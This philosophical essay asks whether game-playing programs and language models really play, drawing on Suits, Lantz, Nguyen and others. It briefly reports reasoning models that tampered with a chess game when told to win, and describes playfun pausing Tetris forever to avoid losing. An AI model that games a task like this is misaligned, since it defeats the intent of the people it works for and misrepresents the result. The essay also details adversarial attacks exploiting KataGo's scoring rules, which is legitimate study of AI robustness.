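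A model could predict these ratings without finding anything fun and still know something about why people play. A tone-deaf concert promoter can know which songs will fill a hall, and a good deal about why people go to concerts. A model that can explain that a game is dull because the first player always wins has similar knowledge about games. A more serious objection is that the promoter may know only which songs sell. If he can't say what people like about them, he won't know which songs will sell when tastes change. Ratings of 121 small variants of one game don't test whether a model has the same limitation.

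People's ratings also depend on more than the game. In *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025), people invented board games and then rated them. They generally expected their games to be fun, but their ratings were almost unrelated to those of a program that imitates how novices judge a game. They also tended to prefer games that seldom end in a draw, yet often invented games in which they expected draws. An inventor's pride in a game is a good reason to want to play it, but it can't be inferred from the rules.

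## Playing as an attitude

The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Elements of Sport* (1973) that being a player depends partly on one's reason for accepting the rules. If he is right, a program could make every move a champion makes and still not be playing chess.

### The four parts of playing a game

Golf shows how the definition works. A golfer tries to bring about a particular state of affairs, a ball in a hole, using only the permitted means, which are strokes with a club. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in. She accepts the rules just because they make golf possible. Suits calls this acceptance the lusory attitude, from *ludus*, the Latin word for a game. He shortens the definition of playing a game to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

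In golf, getting the ball in the hole is what Bernard Suits calls a pre-lusory goal, meaning one that people can describe without mentioning the game. Reaching that goal is different from winning. A runner who cuts across the infield may cross the line first, but she hasn't won the race. In chess, the pre-lusory goal is to get the pieces into a checkmate pattern, according to the New Statesman (2019). A child could do that in a few seconds if she could put the pieces anywhere. *Playing with Art in Suits' Utopia* makes the same point about backgammon, where a player can't simply place all her counters at the end of the board.

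| Part | Golfer | Person playing chess | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A ball in a hole | A checkmate pattern | The position with the highest score |
| Permitted means | Strokes with a club | Legal moves, in turn | Legal moves, in turn |
| Restricting rules | No carrying the ball | No moving twice in a row | No moving twice in a row |
| Lusory attitude | Accepts the rules so that there can be golf | Accepts the rules so that there can be chess | None that anyone has found |

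A possible objection to the first part, that an engine doesn't try to do anything, isn't specific to games, since it would apply equally to a program that plans delivery routes. An engine satisfies the second part because it keeps to legal moves more strictly than any person.

An engine may satisfy the third part even though it has no better means to give up. It can't move twice in a row or lift the enemy king off the board, but a person who plays chess by post can't reach her opponent's board either, and she is still playing. The rules forbid these means whether or not a particular player could use them.

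The remaining part, the fourth, is the lusory attitude, which Suits defines as "the knowing acceptance of constitutive rules" for the sake of the activity they make possible. An engine contains the rules of chess, but nothing in it accepts them, and it has no reason to.

*What Is a Game?*, an earlier paper by Suits (1967), explains why the reason for following a rule matters. Professor Snooze has fallen asleep beside a man-eating plant, on a lawn with a sign saying "Keep off the grass". A colleague decides to see whether he can save Snooze without walking on the grass. He runs to the athletics building, signs out a vaulting pole to prod Snooze with, and comes back too late. He remarks that at least he played the game. Another colleague might do exactly the same things because he believes that he must honour every law equally. The two men have the same goal and follow the same rule, but for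 different reasons. So on this definition, a record of an engine's moves can't show that it is playing.

The attitude doesn't require liking the game. Suits separates it from a player's other aims, such as winning money or admiration. A professional who has come to hate golf still accepts its rules because they make possible the game she is paid to play. So the fact that Stockfish doesn't enjoy chess isn't enough to show that it lacks the attitude.

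### A card with instructions for blackjack

The game designer Frank Lantz argued in 2024 that no existing program can play a game. His main example is a card that lists the best move in blackjack, such as taking another card or stopping, for each combination of the player's hand and the dealer's visible card. In his view, a person who follows the card is playing blackjack but the card is not, because the card is a strategy, and a player is someone who picks strategies, follows them and abandons them.

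Mathematically, a strategy is a function that assigns a move to every situation. The card stores those moves in advance, while Stockfish computes them during play. Lantz would say that computing the moves doesn't turn a strategy into a player. He regards AlphaGo as a very complex strategy that sees moves with superhuman sharpness but not the game itself.

The dealer isn't playing either, although she has cards and takes turns. She has to stop at 17. If she forgets, the players can halt the game and demand a correction, much as tennis players would if the wind blew down the net. The casino does seem to be playing. It chooses to offer blackjack, sets the stakes, decides when to shuffle, notices how it is doing, and can change its methods or quit.

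Lantz connects this with KataGo's defeats by rings of stones. The program can't see that it keeps losing to a weak player, but its developers can, and they mind and decide to do something about it. Lantz says their response is "what playing a game looks like". He doesn't think the problem is insoluble, and he allows that a large enough card could perhaps tell blackjack from gin rummy.

His examples of players include a small child who barely understands the rules, a dog playing fetch, his three-year-old granddaughter and his late cat. He says that Go programs, unlike the cat, have no concept of a game or of winning and losing. But it is hard to believe that the cat had those concepts. If the cat played, then seeing the game must take much less than a theory of games. Perhaps it takes only what a cat shows when it pounces on a piece of string, stops to wash, and returns to the string.

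A second difficulty is that a self-play network does change its strategy in response to results, though only in training, not during a match. KataGo's developers chose the ring positions for its retraining, but most of its skill came from millions of games that no person watched. If a casino can play, though it is only an arrangement of people, equipment and rules, someone could say the same of a network together with its training procedure. Lantz can answer that the casino decides whether to offer blackjack, while nothing in the training procedure decides whether to take up Go. This seems right, but the argument then depends on choosing to play instead of on noticing defeats.

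Lantz also shows how unreliable our intuitions about what counts as playing can be. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player can fight a villain called Mengsk in the story or choose an "AI" opponent from a menu. Most people would say that the villain is part of the game and that the menu opponent is playing it. But if both ran on the same code, the player would face the same moves from each, and only the label would differ.

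One of Lantz's friends objected that an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings and that Deep Blue was a brilliant chess player, "full stop". An ordinary use of "play" supports him, since people say that Stockfish played a knight move, but they also say that a radio plays music. Neither usage is much evidence of what a program understands, so the friend and Lantz can both be right.

### Players who had no choice

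Suits's definition requires players to accept the rules voluntarily, which may be too strict even for people. Lantz isn't sure whether a guest at a card party is playing if the others bully her into being the fourth at bridge. Reiland, in *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, thinks that people can certainly be forced to play. In the television series *Squid Game*, the organisers confine 456 heavily indebted people and make them play children's games, and guards shoot the losers. The contestants accept the rules to stay alive, but most are plainly playing Red Light, Green Light.

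Reiland therefore changes the fourth part. Someone has to put the rules in force so that the activity is possible, but it need not be the players. Players usually do this themselves by agreeing to play, whereas in *Squid Game* the man in charge does it for them. The change also explains how people can play a game with complicated rules that only the officials fully know.

Reiland also responds to an objection from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who asks why a driver who keeps to the speed limit isn't playing a game, since the driver accepts a rule that forbids a quicker way home. Reiland replies that the traffic authority made the rule for safety, not to create a new activity. A closed-book exam is a game on this account, because the teacher sets the goal of answering the questions and forbids the easiest way of reaching it. However, it is a game that somebody always has to impose.

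This seems to support the claim that engines play. Stockfish's programmers wrote the rules of chess into it so that there could be chess, and the organisers of a tournament put the same rules in force. Stockfish may then be playing without having chosen to, much as the contestants are. But putting a rule in force for someone is different from building it into something. The contestants know that they mustn't move on a red light, and some of them move anyway. The organisers of a board-game evening also put rules in force about dice, but only the players have to follow them.

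If a fault in Stockfish's code produced an illegal move in a tournament, the organisers would complain to its developers. This suggests that the rules apply to the developers, who compete with each other through their programs. *Una concepción no hartiana del deporte* (2025) describes greyhound racing as a sport by proxy, in which animals run and people compete. A match between Stockfish and Leela may be similar.

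A language model is closer to the student in the exam, who also didn't ask to play. Someone tells the model the goal and the rules, and it can repeat them, apply them to new cases and say what would count as breaking them. On Reiland's version of the definition, the remaining doubt is whether a model that can state a rule also takes the rule to apply to itself.

### Quarrelling with the game

The philosopher Alva Noë, in *Rage against the machine*, agrees with Lantz that computers don't play, but for a different reason. He thinks that Alan Turing and his successors saw only the clear rules and settled scores of games, and missed that games are also contests that test the players. A child in a chess tournament may be so anxious that she feels sick, and Noë says that a game in which nobody could feel this way would not be recognisable as a human game.

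Noë compares playing a game with playing the piano. A learner has to adapt her posture and fingers to the keys, but she can't do so completely, and she resists. Musicians make something out of this struggle. Similarly, people argue about how to talk, and this changes the language. He thinks criticising an activity is part of doing it. Computers make moves in games that people invented for their own reasons, but computers have no concerns, and "they make no new games".

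Many chess players fit this description. Lantz quotes Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest player ever, as saying that he finds classical chess "stressful and boring". Bobby Fischer, a former world champion, was so tired of memorised openings that he promoted Chess960, a version that shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces.

Still, few chess players invent anything. Someone can play chess every week for thirty years without ever wanting to change a rule. Noë cites the philosopher R. G. Collingwood's observation that painters don't invent painting. So inventing games can't be a requirement for each player. Noë requires only that conflict be possible, but this makes his claim harder to test, because a critic can always say that it isn't possible for a machine.

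Computers now also make new games. In 2007 a program called Ludi, written by Cameron Browne, devised the board game Yavalath by recombining the rules of existing games and testing the results by playing against itself. A player wins by getting four in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. A publisher has sold the game, and people play it. Language models go further in one respect, since they can propose a variant of a game, explain what was wrong with the original, and revise the proposal when someone points out that the first player always wins.

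Noë could reply that Ludi wasn't bored with the old games; Browne wanted new ones and used the program to make them. A language model likewise invents a game because somebody has asked for one. This reply is fair, but human designers also make games on request, and we count those games as their own inventions. The difference would have to be that human designers care how the game turns out and Ludi doesn't. Noë's argument then depends on his claim that computers have no concerns, which his essay supports mainly by describing how many concerns people have.

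### Bodies, feelings and company

Phenomenologists, who study experience as it seems to the person having it, have a third argument against the programs. They say playing involves thoughts and wishes about the game, a body that perceives and acts, and other people who share the game. On this view, a game of tennis exists because the players together treat what they are doing as tennis, not just because they have rackets, a ball and a net. Mota and Duarte (2025) call playing "an intrinsically human and social activity". *A Feel for the Game* adds feeling to the list, because how people feel about things affects what they see as significant. It asks whether a machine can feel any particular way about a game or a move.

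The requirement that a player have a body is the weakest of these, at least for chess. As Suits points out, people can play chess by mail, and how they move the pieces has nothing to do with bodily skill. Even in tennis, having a body wouldn't settle whether a machine is playing. In *Will robots ever play sports?*, Lopez Frias and Pérez Triviño assume for the sake of argument that engineers will build robots that behave just like human athletes. It is still worth asking whether such robots would be taking part in a sport, so the doubt must be about something other than their bodies.

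The social requirement has the awkward consequence that someone who spends an evening playing against Stockfish hasn't been playing chess, since a game would need two people who share it. A phenomenologist could accept this and say that she has been practising, like someone who hits a tennis ball against a wall. But unlike a wall, Stockfish creates problems that she has to solve within the rules of chess. On Suits's definition she is playing, since she has taken on unnecessary obstacles for the sake of the game, and Stockfish may be one of those obstacles. Lantz similarly regards the simple computer opponents in his favourite video game as features of the game, not as players.

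People also play some games alone, such as patience. The phenomenologist can say that the solitary player learned from others what a game is, which is true of almost everyone. It is equally true of a language model, whose training text comes from people who play together. Whether the model has any thoughts or feelings about games is a harder question, the same one about meaning and consciousness that Searle's chess room raises.

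### "This is play"

Play among animals challenges the view that playing is intrinsically human, and it may also show how little playing requires. In 1952, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson watched two young monkeys at a zoo in San Francisco. Their behavior looked like fighting but wasn't, and both monkeys evidently knew this. In a 1955 paper, Bateson inferred that they must be able to exchange a signal meaning "this is play". A playful nip stands for a bite, but it doesn't mean what a bite would mean. Dogs signal play by bowing, with their front legs flat on the ground and their hindquarters in the air.

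A puppy that bows and then growls can play without knowing that games exist, knowing any rules in Suits's sense, or pursuing a goal by roundabout means. It only has to treat a growl differently when the growl is part of the romp. The six-year-old who thinks her grandfather took her queen because he was cross lacks this ability, though her little brother has it.

*Philosophy of Games* (Nguyen, 2017) describes two older accounts that separate this ability from skill at games. The historian Johan Huizinga said that players step out of ordinary life into a "magic circle", where actions don't have their usual consequences, so someone who attacks a friend in a game shouldn't be blamed for it afterwards. The sociologist Roger Caillois distinguished the impulse to explore and romp about, as when children roll in the mud, from the impulse to regulate and measure, as when adults wrestle in front of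 a judge. Stockfish's play is more regulated and measured than any wrestler's, but Stockfish has nothing like the impulse to romp about.

The least demanding concept of playing that still excludes the blackjack card would then be treating an activity as set apart from its serious counterpart. A chess engine doesn't do even this. Stockfish can't treat capturing a queen as a pretend attack, because no attack is ever real for it. A much stronger engine would be in the same position if it dealt only with chess, so the reason isn't that Stockfish is too simple.

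A language model can at least handle both playful and serious threats. It can write a threat as a character in the party game Werewolf and recognise a real one in an email. A tester could give a model the same hostile sentence inside a game and outside one, without saying which was which, and see whether it responds differently. If it did so reliably, and also detected when another player had stopped joking and was really upset, it would be doing something much like what the monkeys did. This would show that the model can keep track of whether an action counts as play, which most engines don't need to do, but not that it was having fun.

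### An aim for the afternoon

People can also want to win for an hour and then stop wanting it. Nguyen explains this by contrasting games with practical life, where people choose means for the sake of an end they value independently. In a game, they choose an arbitrary end for the sake of the means. If a basketball player only valued getting the ball through the hoop, she could bring a stepladder to an empty court. She takes up the goal because she wants to try to reach it while dribbling against opponents.

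In his later book *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), Nguyen calls this striving play. A striving player really tries to win, but she cares about winning only temporarily and for the sake of the struggle. His examples include party games such as Twister, in which players twist round one another on a mat. Falling over is the best part, but it is only funny if everyone was trying to stay up.

The grandfather is a striving player. During the game he wants to checkmate the girl, and he thinks hard about how to do it. He also wants a pleasant afternoon, and he will be delighted if he loses. Nothing in a chess engine corresponds to these two levels. It pursues checkmate whenever it is running, but not for the sake of any further aim. The pursuit ends when the engine is switched off, not because the engine has put the aim aside.

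Language models fit the pattern somewhat better. A model adopts the aim of winning when prompted to, and in the next conversation it may be helping someone with a tax return. It seems to adopt the aim because it was asked to, not for the pleasure of the struggle, but that doesn't necessarily disqualify it. A babysitter who plays snakes and ladders only because the child asked her to is still playing. We would begin to doubt that if she kept moving the counter after the child had fallen asleep, because her reason for playing would be gone.

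### What it takes to cheat

According to Suits, a cheat isn't playing and so can't win. A poker player who hits an opponent on the head and takes his money hasn't won at poker. He has replaced the aim of winning with the aim of getting money. Reiland disagrees, because someone can only cheat at a game whose rules are in force for him. It would be strange if a tournament player stopped playing when she hid a card in her sleeve and started again when she next followed suit. Suits's view also seems too strict about people who don't aim to win. He calls them triflers and denies that they are really playing, so a father who lets his daughter beat him at chess wouldn't be playing either.

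The two philosophers agree that cheating requires some relation to the rules. To cheat, someone has to know the rule, know that the others expect her to keep it, and break it while she benefits from their trust. A pigeon that lands on a chessboard and knocks over the king hasn't cheated, and neither has a beginner who moves her knight wrongly by mistake or an engine with a fault in its code. Only someone who could have accepted the rules can cheat, so Stockfish can't, although people often use it to cheat.

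In some experiments, reasoning models told to win at chess tampered with the game. Whether they cheated depends on what they took the instruction to mean. Suits imagines a man, Smith, who wants to get from A to C by the quickest route, through B. An official tells him there is a rule against it. Smith is baffled because he doesn't know he has wandered into a race. If he went through B anyway, he would reach C before the runners, but he wouldn't have cheated them. A model that treats "win" simply as a result to produce is in much the same position as Smith.

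Another model might know that the person wanted a game of chess, produce a win by some other means, and present it as an honest one. That would be cheating, if programs can cheat at all. It would also be better evidence of understanding chess as a game than any number of legal moves from Stockfish, because the model would have to know what the person thought the two of them were doing.

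## Ending a game under its own rules

A player who wants to win only while the game lasts also has to notice when there is nothing left to win. Sometimes the rules settle this, as in chess, where checkmate ends the game even if neither player notices it. At other times the players have to judge for themselves that the game is decided, and the rules only give them ways to act on that judgement.

### Four endings

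| Ending | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|
| The rules end the game, as with checkmate | Whether the king is in check and has any legal way out |
| Both players pass, as in Go | Whether any move would still gain something, and which stones are doomed |
| One player resigns | Whether this opponent could still fail to win |
| The players agree to a draw | Whether playing on is worth the risk to either of them |

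Checkmate requires the least judgement. A chess program lists the legal moves, and if there are none, the game is over. It is checkmate if the king is in check and a draw by stalemate if it isn't. The six-year-old may overlook a checkmate, but her grandfather can prove it to her by going through the squares one by one. He can't prove this way that she should resign, because she still has legal moves and he might make a mistake.

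In Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Late in a game, most moves either fill in the player's own territory or throw away a stone in the opponent's. Players pass when they see no useful move, so the game can end even if both have overlooked one.

### Resigning at a threshold

AlphaGo Zero resigned if its search estimated a result below a threshold for both the current position and the position after its best move. The estimates ranged from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Since its games had no draws, an estimate of $v$ corresponds to a winning chance of $(1+v)/2$, so an estimate of −0.9 is a 5 per cent chance.

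DeepMind's training software set the threshold automatically. If the program had resigned every game that looked lost, nobody could have found out which of them it might have saved. So in a tenth of its training games the software switched resignation off and had the program play to the end. It then chose the threshold so that

$$\frac{\text{games a player would have resigned but won}}{\text{games a player would have resigned}}<0.05.$$

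Each round of training had 25,000 games, so about 2,500 went to the end. Suppose that with a threshold of −0.9, a player would have resigned 2,000 of these games but went on to win 80 of them, or 4 per cent. With a threshold of −0.8, a player would have resigned 2,200 but won 154 of them, or 7 per cent. A threshold of −0.9 is therefore acceptable, but −0.8 is too high.

The rule uses the program's estimate of its chances against itself. In *On the accuracy of winrates*, on a Go forum, dfan explains that AlphaGo Zero's estimate is supposed to be the share of games it would win from a position if it played both sides. A person considers her actual opponent, so the grandfather might play on without a rook against the girl but resign the same position against a club champion. The rule also depends on the estimate being accurate. When KataGo loses to a ring of stones, its estimate usually favors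 it until almost the last moment, so the rule would not lead it to resign.

A program also needs a way to communicate its decision. According to GNU Go's developers, the first version of the protocol this older Go program used to exchange moves with other software had no option to resign. The second version added one, but they still had to warn users when release 3.6 began resigning, because some of the other software wasn't designed to handle it.

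### Agreeing to a draw

Suppose a chess player thinks she will win with probability $w$, draw with probability $d$ and lose with probability $l$. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point, so a draw now is better than playing on if

$$\tfrac12>w+\tfrac12d,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad l>w.$$

A player who cares only about her expected points should accept a draw if she is more likely to lose than to win. If her opponent has the same aim and makes the same estimates, he should refuse, because he is more likely to win. Two such players will both be content with a draw only when their chances are equal. Human players agree to draws more often than that, because one of them is tired, dislikes risk or needs only half a point to win the tournament.

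Chess engines seldom decide whether to agree to a draw. UCI, the protocol that most of them use, has no message for offering one, but the software that runs the match can declare it. An organiser might have the software do this after move 40 if both engines have scored the position within ten centipawns of equality for eight moves in a row. This rule works badly for fortresses. It would have let the game with Leela's fortress continue, because Stockfish scored itself as winning.

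Some engines also have a setting called contempt, which adjusts the score they give a draw. With a contempt of 20 centipawns, the engine scores a draw as −20, so it will repeat a position to get a draw only if it evaluates its own position as at least a fifth of a pawn worse. An operator can raise the setting against a weak opponent and make it negative against a strong one. This is something like the grandfather's adjustment for the girl, except that the operator, not the engine, has to make it.

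### The first attack on KataGo

When two people finish a game of Go, they usually agree on which stones are dead, meaning the opponent could capture them if play went on. They remove these stones and count the score. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee. Computers need a rule that doesn't depend on agreement, and many use the Tromp-Taylor rules. Under these rules, every stone still on the board counts for its owner, and an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones.

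The difference can reverse the result. Suppose Black holds a corner with 20 stones and 70 empty points, and has scattered another 25 stones across the rest of the board, where White could easily capture them all. White has 45 stones there, and the other 201 points are empty. Leaving aside White's bonus for moving second, two human players would remove the scattered stones and score the game 271 to 90 for White. But if every empty area outside the corner touches a black stone, White scores only its 45 stones under the Tromp-Taylor rules, and Black wins with 115 points.

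In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the first version of their paper on KataGo, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a network that produced positions like this. It took a corner and left a few weak stones in KataGo's area. When KataGo passed, the attacking network passed too, which ended the game. In a sample of 250 games against KataGo without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5 per cent. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points and was one move away from losing by 86.

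A little searching prevented most of these losses. With 64 search steps per move, KataGo lost at most 54 per cent of its games, and with 128 it lost fewer than one in ten. Wang and colleagues also patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory. KataGo then won all 1,600 games against the attack. This patch led their network to find the ring attack.

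The patch made KataGo worse at ending games. Against the attacking network, the average game grew from 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game, and Wang and colleagues admit that a program that keeps playing decided games is frustrating for people. The patch also created a new weakness in a position called a seki, where whichever player moves first loses their stones, so both leave it alone. In one example, the ordinary KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points. The patched version, barred from passing, had to move, lost its stones in the seki and would have lost the game by 25.5. Players sometimes need to pass, so a ban on passing can't replace judgement about when to do it.

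### A lack of understanding or a mismatch of rules

Many Go players thought KataGo had done nothing wrong. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a discussion on the Online Go Server's forum, one player objected that the researchers hadn't beaten KataGo: "they just beat the server, or the ruleset or whichever it is". All the rules available on that server let players remove dead stones, so KataGo would have won there. The same player thought a version of KataGo that first captured every dead stone would be no fun to play against. On the forum LessWrong, a participant in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* thought KataGo deserved congratulations for playing the game people care about, even though that meant losing under rules designed to be easy for computers.

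One of the researchers answered in the same discussion that KataGo had lost by "a technicality that KataGo was trained to be aware of". KataGo trains under many sets of rules, and its network receives the current rules as part of its input. Some of these rule sets remove dead stones automatically, but only stones that could not survive even if their owner made any number of moves in a row. The scattered stones in the published games didn't meet that condition. The researchers had also switched off the optional setting that makes KataGo pass more readily to suit human opponents.

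Another participant replied that KataGo's programmers had given it the rule, but its training may have included hardly any positions where the rule mattered. He compared KataGo to a driver on a road strewn with lifelike dummies of children, where one in a thousand is a real child. A tired driver might well hit the real one, but driving schools needn't start preparing people for such roads. He thought the proper remedy was KataGo's search, which only has to check what happens if both sides pass.

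Both sides are partly right. KataGo judged the stones correctly, because it could have captured them. But it misjudged what would happen if it passed, even though it had received the rules as input. The mismatch with human rules explains why Go players found the loss unimpressive, but it doesn't explain why KataGo put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent in games it nearly always lost. A network can learn to judge these positions, since the attacking network predicted that it would win 98.6 per cent of the time and won 98.8 per cent.

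Still, this is a small gap in KataGo's understanding. A professional playing under unfamiliar computer rules might also pass too early. She would probably do it only once, but KataGo's network is fixed, so it would repeat the mistake every time, and people can exploit that. A moderator of the Online Go Server recalls in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that a cheat once found a way to make a bot pass too early and used it from several accounts. The moderator took the affected bots offline for a few days until their owners made the fix, which was fairly easy. FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* likewise describes the passing attack as much easier to defend against than the ring attack.

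### The paused Tetris game

In the video game Tetris, blocks fall from the top of the screen, and the player tries to pack them into complete rows, which then disappear. The game ends if the pile reaches the top. There is no opponent and, in the usual version, no way to win.

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy described a program called playfun that learned to play old Nintendo games from a short recording of a person playing. A companion program looked for numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up during the recording. Playfun treated any further increase in them as progress. It tried many sequences of button presses from the current state of the game, chose the one with the best prospects, played ten frames of it (about a sixth of a second) and repeated the search.

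Playfun didn't complete a single row in Tetris, perhaps because placing a block earns a few points and so looked like progress wherever the block landed. It paused the game just before the block that would have made it lose, and never resumed.

While the game was paused, playfun compared its options again every ten frames, and staying paused kept scoring better than losing. It therefore never gave up the chance of a better result, as someone who stops playing does. Murphy saw similar behaviour in Bubble Bobble, a game about dinosaurs that trap monsters in bubbles. On its last life, playfun paused for about a thousand frames while it tried one continuation after another. When it found a good one, it resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suspected that pausing even scored as slight progress, because some of the numbers in memory, such as the current place in the music, kept going up.

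Playfun could therefore avoid finishing the game indefinitely. A child who is losing at chess can do the same by leaving the board and not coming back, but she knows that she is avoiding a defeat and that somebody is waiting for her. AlphaGo Zero also predicts that it is about to lose, but it resigns. The programs behave differently because their programmers made them respond differently to a bad prediction, so neither program's behaviour is good evidence that it understands what it means to finish a game.

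### What a threshold leaves out

AlphaGo Zero's resignation threshold captures much of the judgement that a game is decided. It separates positions where playing on might change the result from those where it almost certainly won't. Its makers also checked how often it was wrong, whereas few people could say how many of their own resigned games they might have saved. The open-source Go program Leela Zero includes a script, *resign_analysis.py*, that makes a similar check by sorting resignations into "Correct" and "Wrong".

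A resignation can be correct in this sense and still be unkind. If the girl is two moves away from her first checkmate, her grandfather will play on and let her deliver it, although he has known for ten minutes that his position is lost. He would have resigned as soon as he knew if he were playing a friend who had a train to catch. His estimate of the position is the same in both cases, but he also considers how much the remaining moves matter to the other person.

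Playing on for too long can be rude, and it can even win games. One player on the Online Go Server's forum calls this "the old defeat by boredom" and says he has lost to plenty of beginners that way. AlphaGo Zero avoids wasting time in lost games, but its designers wanted to save computing time. KataGo's optional setting for passing comes closer to courtesy, since its developers added it for the sake of human opponents. The consideration was the developers', however, and with the setting on, KataGo would play the same way against another program. Programmers could go further and set different thresholds for ending a game against beginners and against people in a hurry, but the program would then need information about its opponent that the board doesn't provide.

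## Stopping a game for reasons outside it

The grandfather plays on in a lost position so that the girl can deliver her checkmate, but he would abandon the game at once if he smelled burning from the kitchen. Nothing in the rules of chess or the position on the board would give him that reason to stop. In an old story about artificial intelligence, the house is on fire and a chess program finds a brilliant move while the room fills with smoke.

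People usually tell the story of the chess program that plays on in a burning room to show that brilliant chess isn't the same as intelligence. We would think a person foolish or ill if she stayed at the board admiring her sacrifice while the curtains burned, however good the move was. Part of the complaint is just that the program is narrow. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that narrow systems seem to rank below us, even when they do some tasks better, because they can do only one or a few. But a pocket calculator would also keep adding correctly in a burning room, and people don't tell the story about calculators. The chess version seems to make the further point that a chess player should know she is only playing, whereas a sum might be important.

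### The robot in Moscow

In July 2022, at the Moscow Chess Open, a chess-playing robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The Washington Times (2022) describes a video in which the robot's arm removes a piece from the board and the boy quickly moves one of his own to the same square. The arm reaches for the new piece and grips his finger instead. Freeing him took about 15 seconds. According to AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022), four adults rushed in to help. The organisers had rented the robot, which had appeared at many earlier events without incident.

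Chess officials and players disagreed about the cause. Angelova and McCluskey (2022), in *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*, quote the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, who thought that the operators had overlooked some flaws and that the boy had hurried the robot. The grandmaster Sergey Karjakin blamed "some kind of software error or something", according to The Irish Times' *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (2022). Another official, Sergey Smagin, said that the child had apparently violated the safety rules. People joked on social media that the robot was a sore loser, to which O'Sullivan (2022), in *A robot breaks a seven-year-old’s finger*, replies that robots can't be angry.

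Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the first chatbot, described this kind of accident in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In a passage quoted in the essay *Computers can only play games*, he says it makes no difference to a punch press whether its jaws hold a piece of metal or a worker's hand. The Moscow robot likewise seems to have treated whatever stood on that square as the next thing to pick up.

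The safety rules that Smagin mentioned are for working near a machine that doesn't adjust to people, and they aren't part of chess. The granddaughter doesn't need such rules with her grandfather, because if he caught her finger while reaching for a pawn, he would let go at once. But letting go takes very little understanding. Lift doors, for example, reopen when they touch someone's arm. A pressure sensor in the claw might have saved the boy's finger without giving the robot any more knowledge of boys or chess. The accident is therefore much better evidence of careless engineering than of a failure to understand the game.

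### The argument in the story

The story of the burning room suggests the following argument:

1. A player who understands a game knows that other things can matter more.
2. A chess engine represents nothing but the game.
3. So a chess engine lacks part of the understanding that such a player has.

The first premise doesn't require players to notice fires. Suppose Ann, Ben and Clara all keep playing in a burning house. Ann has no sense of smell and hasn't noticed the smoke. If someone shouts "Fire!", she runs out, so she understood all along how little the game matters and only lacked information. Ben, who is four, has noticed the smoke but doesn't see that it has anything to do with him. Clara knows the house is burning and that she is in danger, but she doesn't care and would rather finish her game.

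Chess histories describe someone like Clara, the caliph al-Amin, who was playing while an enemy army closed in on him in Baghdad. When a messenger begged him to attend to the siege, he asked the man to wait because he could see a checkmate coming. The story may be a legend, but nobody takes it to mean that the caliph was confused about chess, only that he had bad priorities. But some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge one thing to matter more than another without being moved by that judgment at least a little. If they are right, Clara only repeats what other people say about fires, and her indifference is a gap in her understanding.

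Stockfish differs from all three. Like Ann, it has no sense of smell, but shouting wouldn't alert it to the fire, because it has no way to receive a shout and no internal representation of a fire. It also doesn't neglect the fire the way Clara does, because a system can neglect only what it could have taken into account.

### What an engine has besides the game

*Computers can only play games* retells Weizenbaum's toy example of a machine that represents nothing outside itself. Someone unrolls toilet paper and lays out two groups of white stones, with black stones around them and a gap in between. An extra black stone serves as a marker, and a die lies next to the paper. The place under the marker holds a white stone, a black stone or nothing, and the die shows one of six faces, so there are 3 × 6 = 18 possible states. For each state, a rule gives the direction to move the marker and the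 face of the die to turn up next. A person who follows the rules joins the two groups of white stones, so the arrangement is an adding machine.

None of the 18 rules covers what to do if the paper catches fire. If a cat takes a white stone, the rules still apply, but the sum will be one too small. The person following the rules can see both events, but the machine, considered as a set of states and rules, has no state that represents either.

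A chess engine is almost as closed as this. The essay follows Weizenbaum in treating chess as purely abstract except for time limits, which are its only contact with the real world. Engines have this contact too. Under the UCI protocol, the software running the match sends the engine the time left on both clocks, and the engine uses it to decide how long to search. UCI also has a "stop" command. Someone who smelled smoke could use it, but the engine would respond by sending the best move it had found so far. A separate command, "quit", ends the program, and neither command includes a reason.

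So the second premise is close enough to the truth for Stockfish. The essay also concludes that computers can only play games, because every program just rearranges symbols by fixed rules that can't refer to anything outside. This argument is close to Searle's about the chess room. It is hard to reconcile with a smoke alarm, whose circuit follows rules as rigid as those of chess but responds to smoke. Weizenbaum's adding machine is also barely a game, since nobody in it has a choice or accepts its rules for the sake of playing.

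### Whether this is part of understanding the game

Someone might accept both premises and still object that a person who knows to leave a burning house knows something about fires rather than chess, since a theory of chess could be complete without mentioning fires.

The objection succeeds if "understanding chess" means understanding the rules, the positions or the aim. It is weaker against the claim that an engine doesn't understand that chess is a game. A surgeon who smells smoke during an operation may stay and finish, at some risk to herself, because a patient's life depends on her work. A chess player who stayed as long would have misjudged what she was doing. The player knows the same facts about fires as the surgeon, so her mistake is about chess, and especially about how much depends on finishing a game.

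A program built to plan operations and one built to play chess wouldn't differ in this way. Each would search for its highest score, and nothing in either would mark one score as less important than the other. This is a better reason than the smoke for saying that a chess engine doesn't know it is playing a game.

### Why a smoke alarm isn't enough

A programmer could answer the story by connecting Stockfish to a smoke alarm and programming it to stop playing when the alarm goes off. The engine would then represent something outside chess. But fire is only one reason to stop. The programmer would also have to add the grandfather's chest pains, a child crying in the next room and a phone call from the hospital, but not a sales call. She would need an exception for smoke from a birthday cake, and that exception could need its own exception, because the candles might set someone's sleeve on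 fire.

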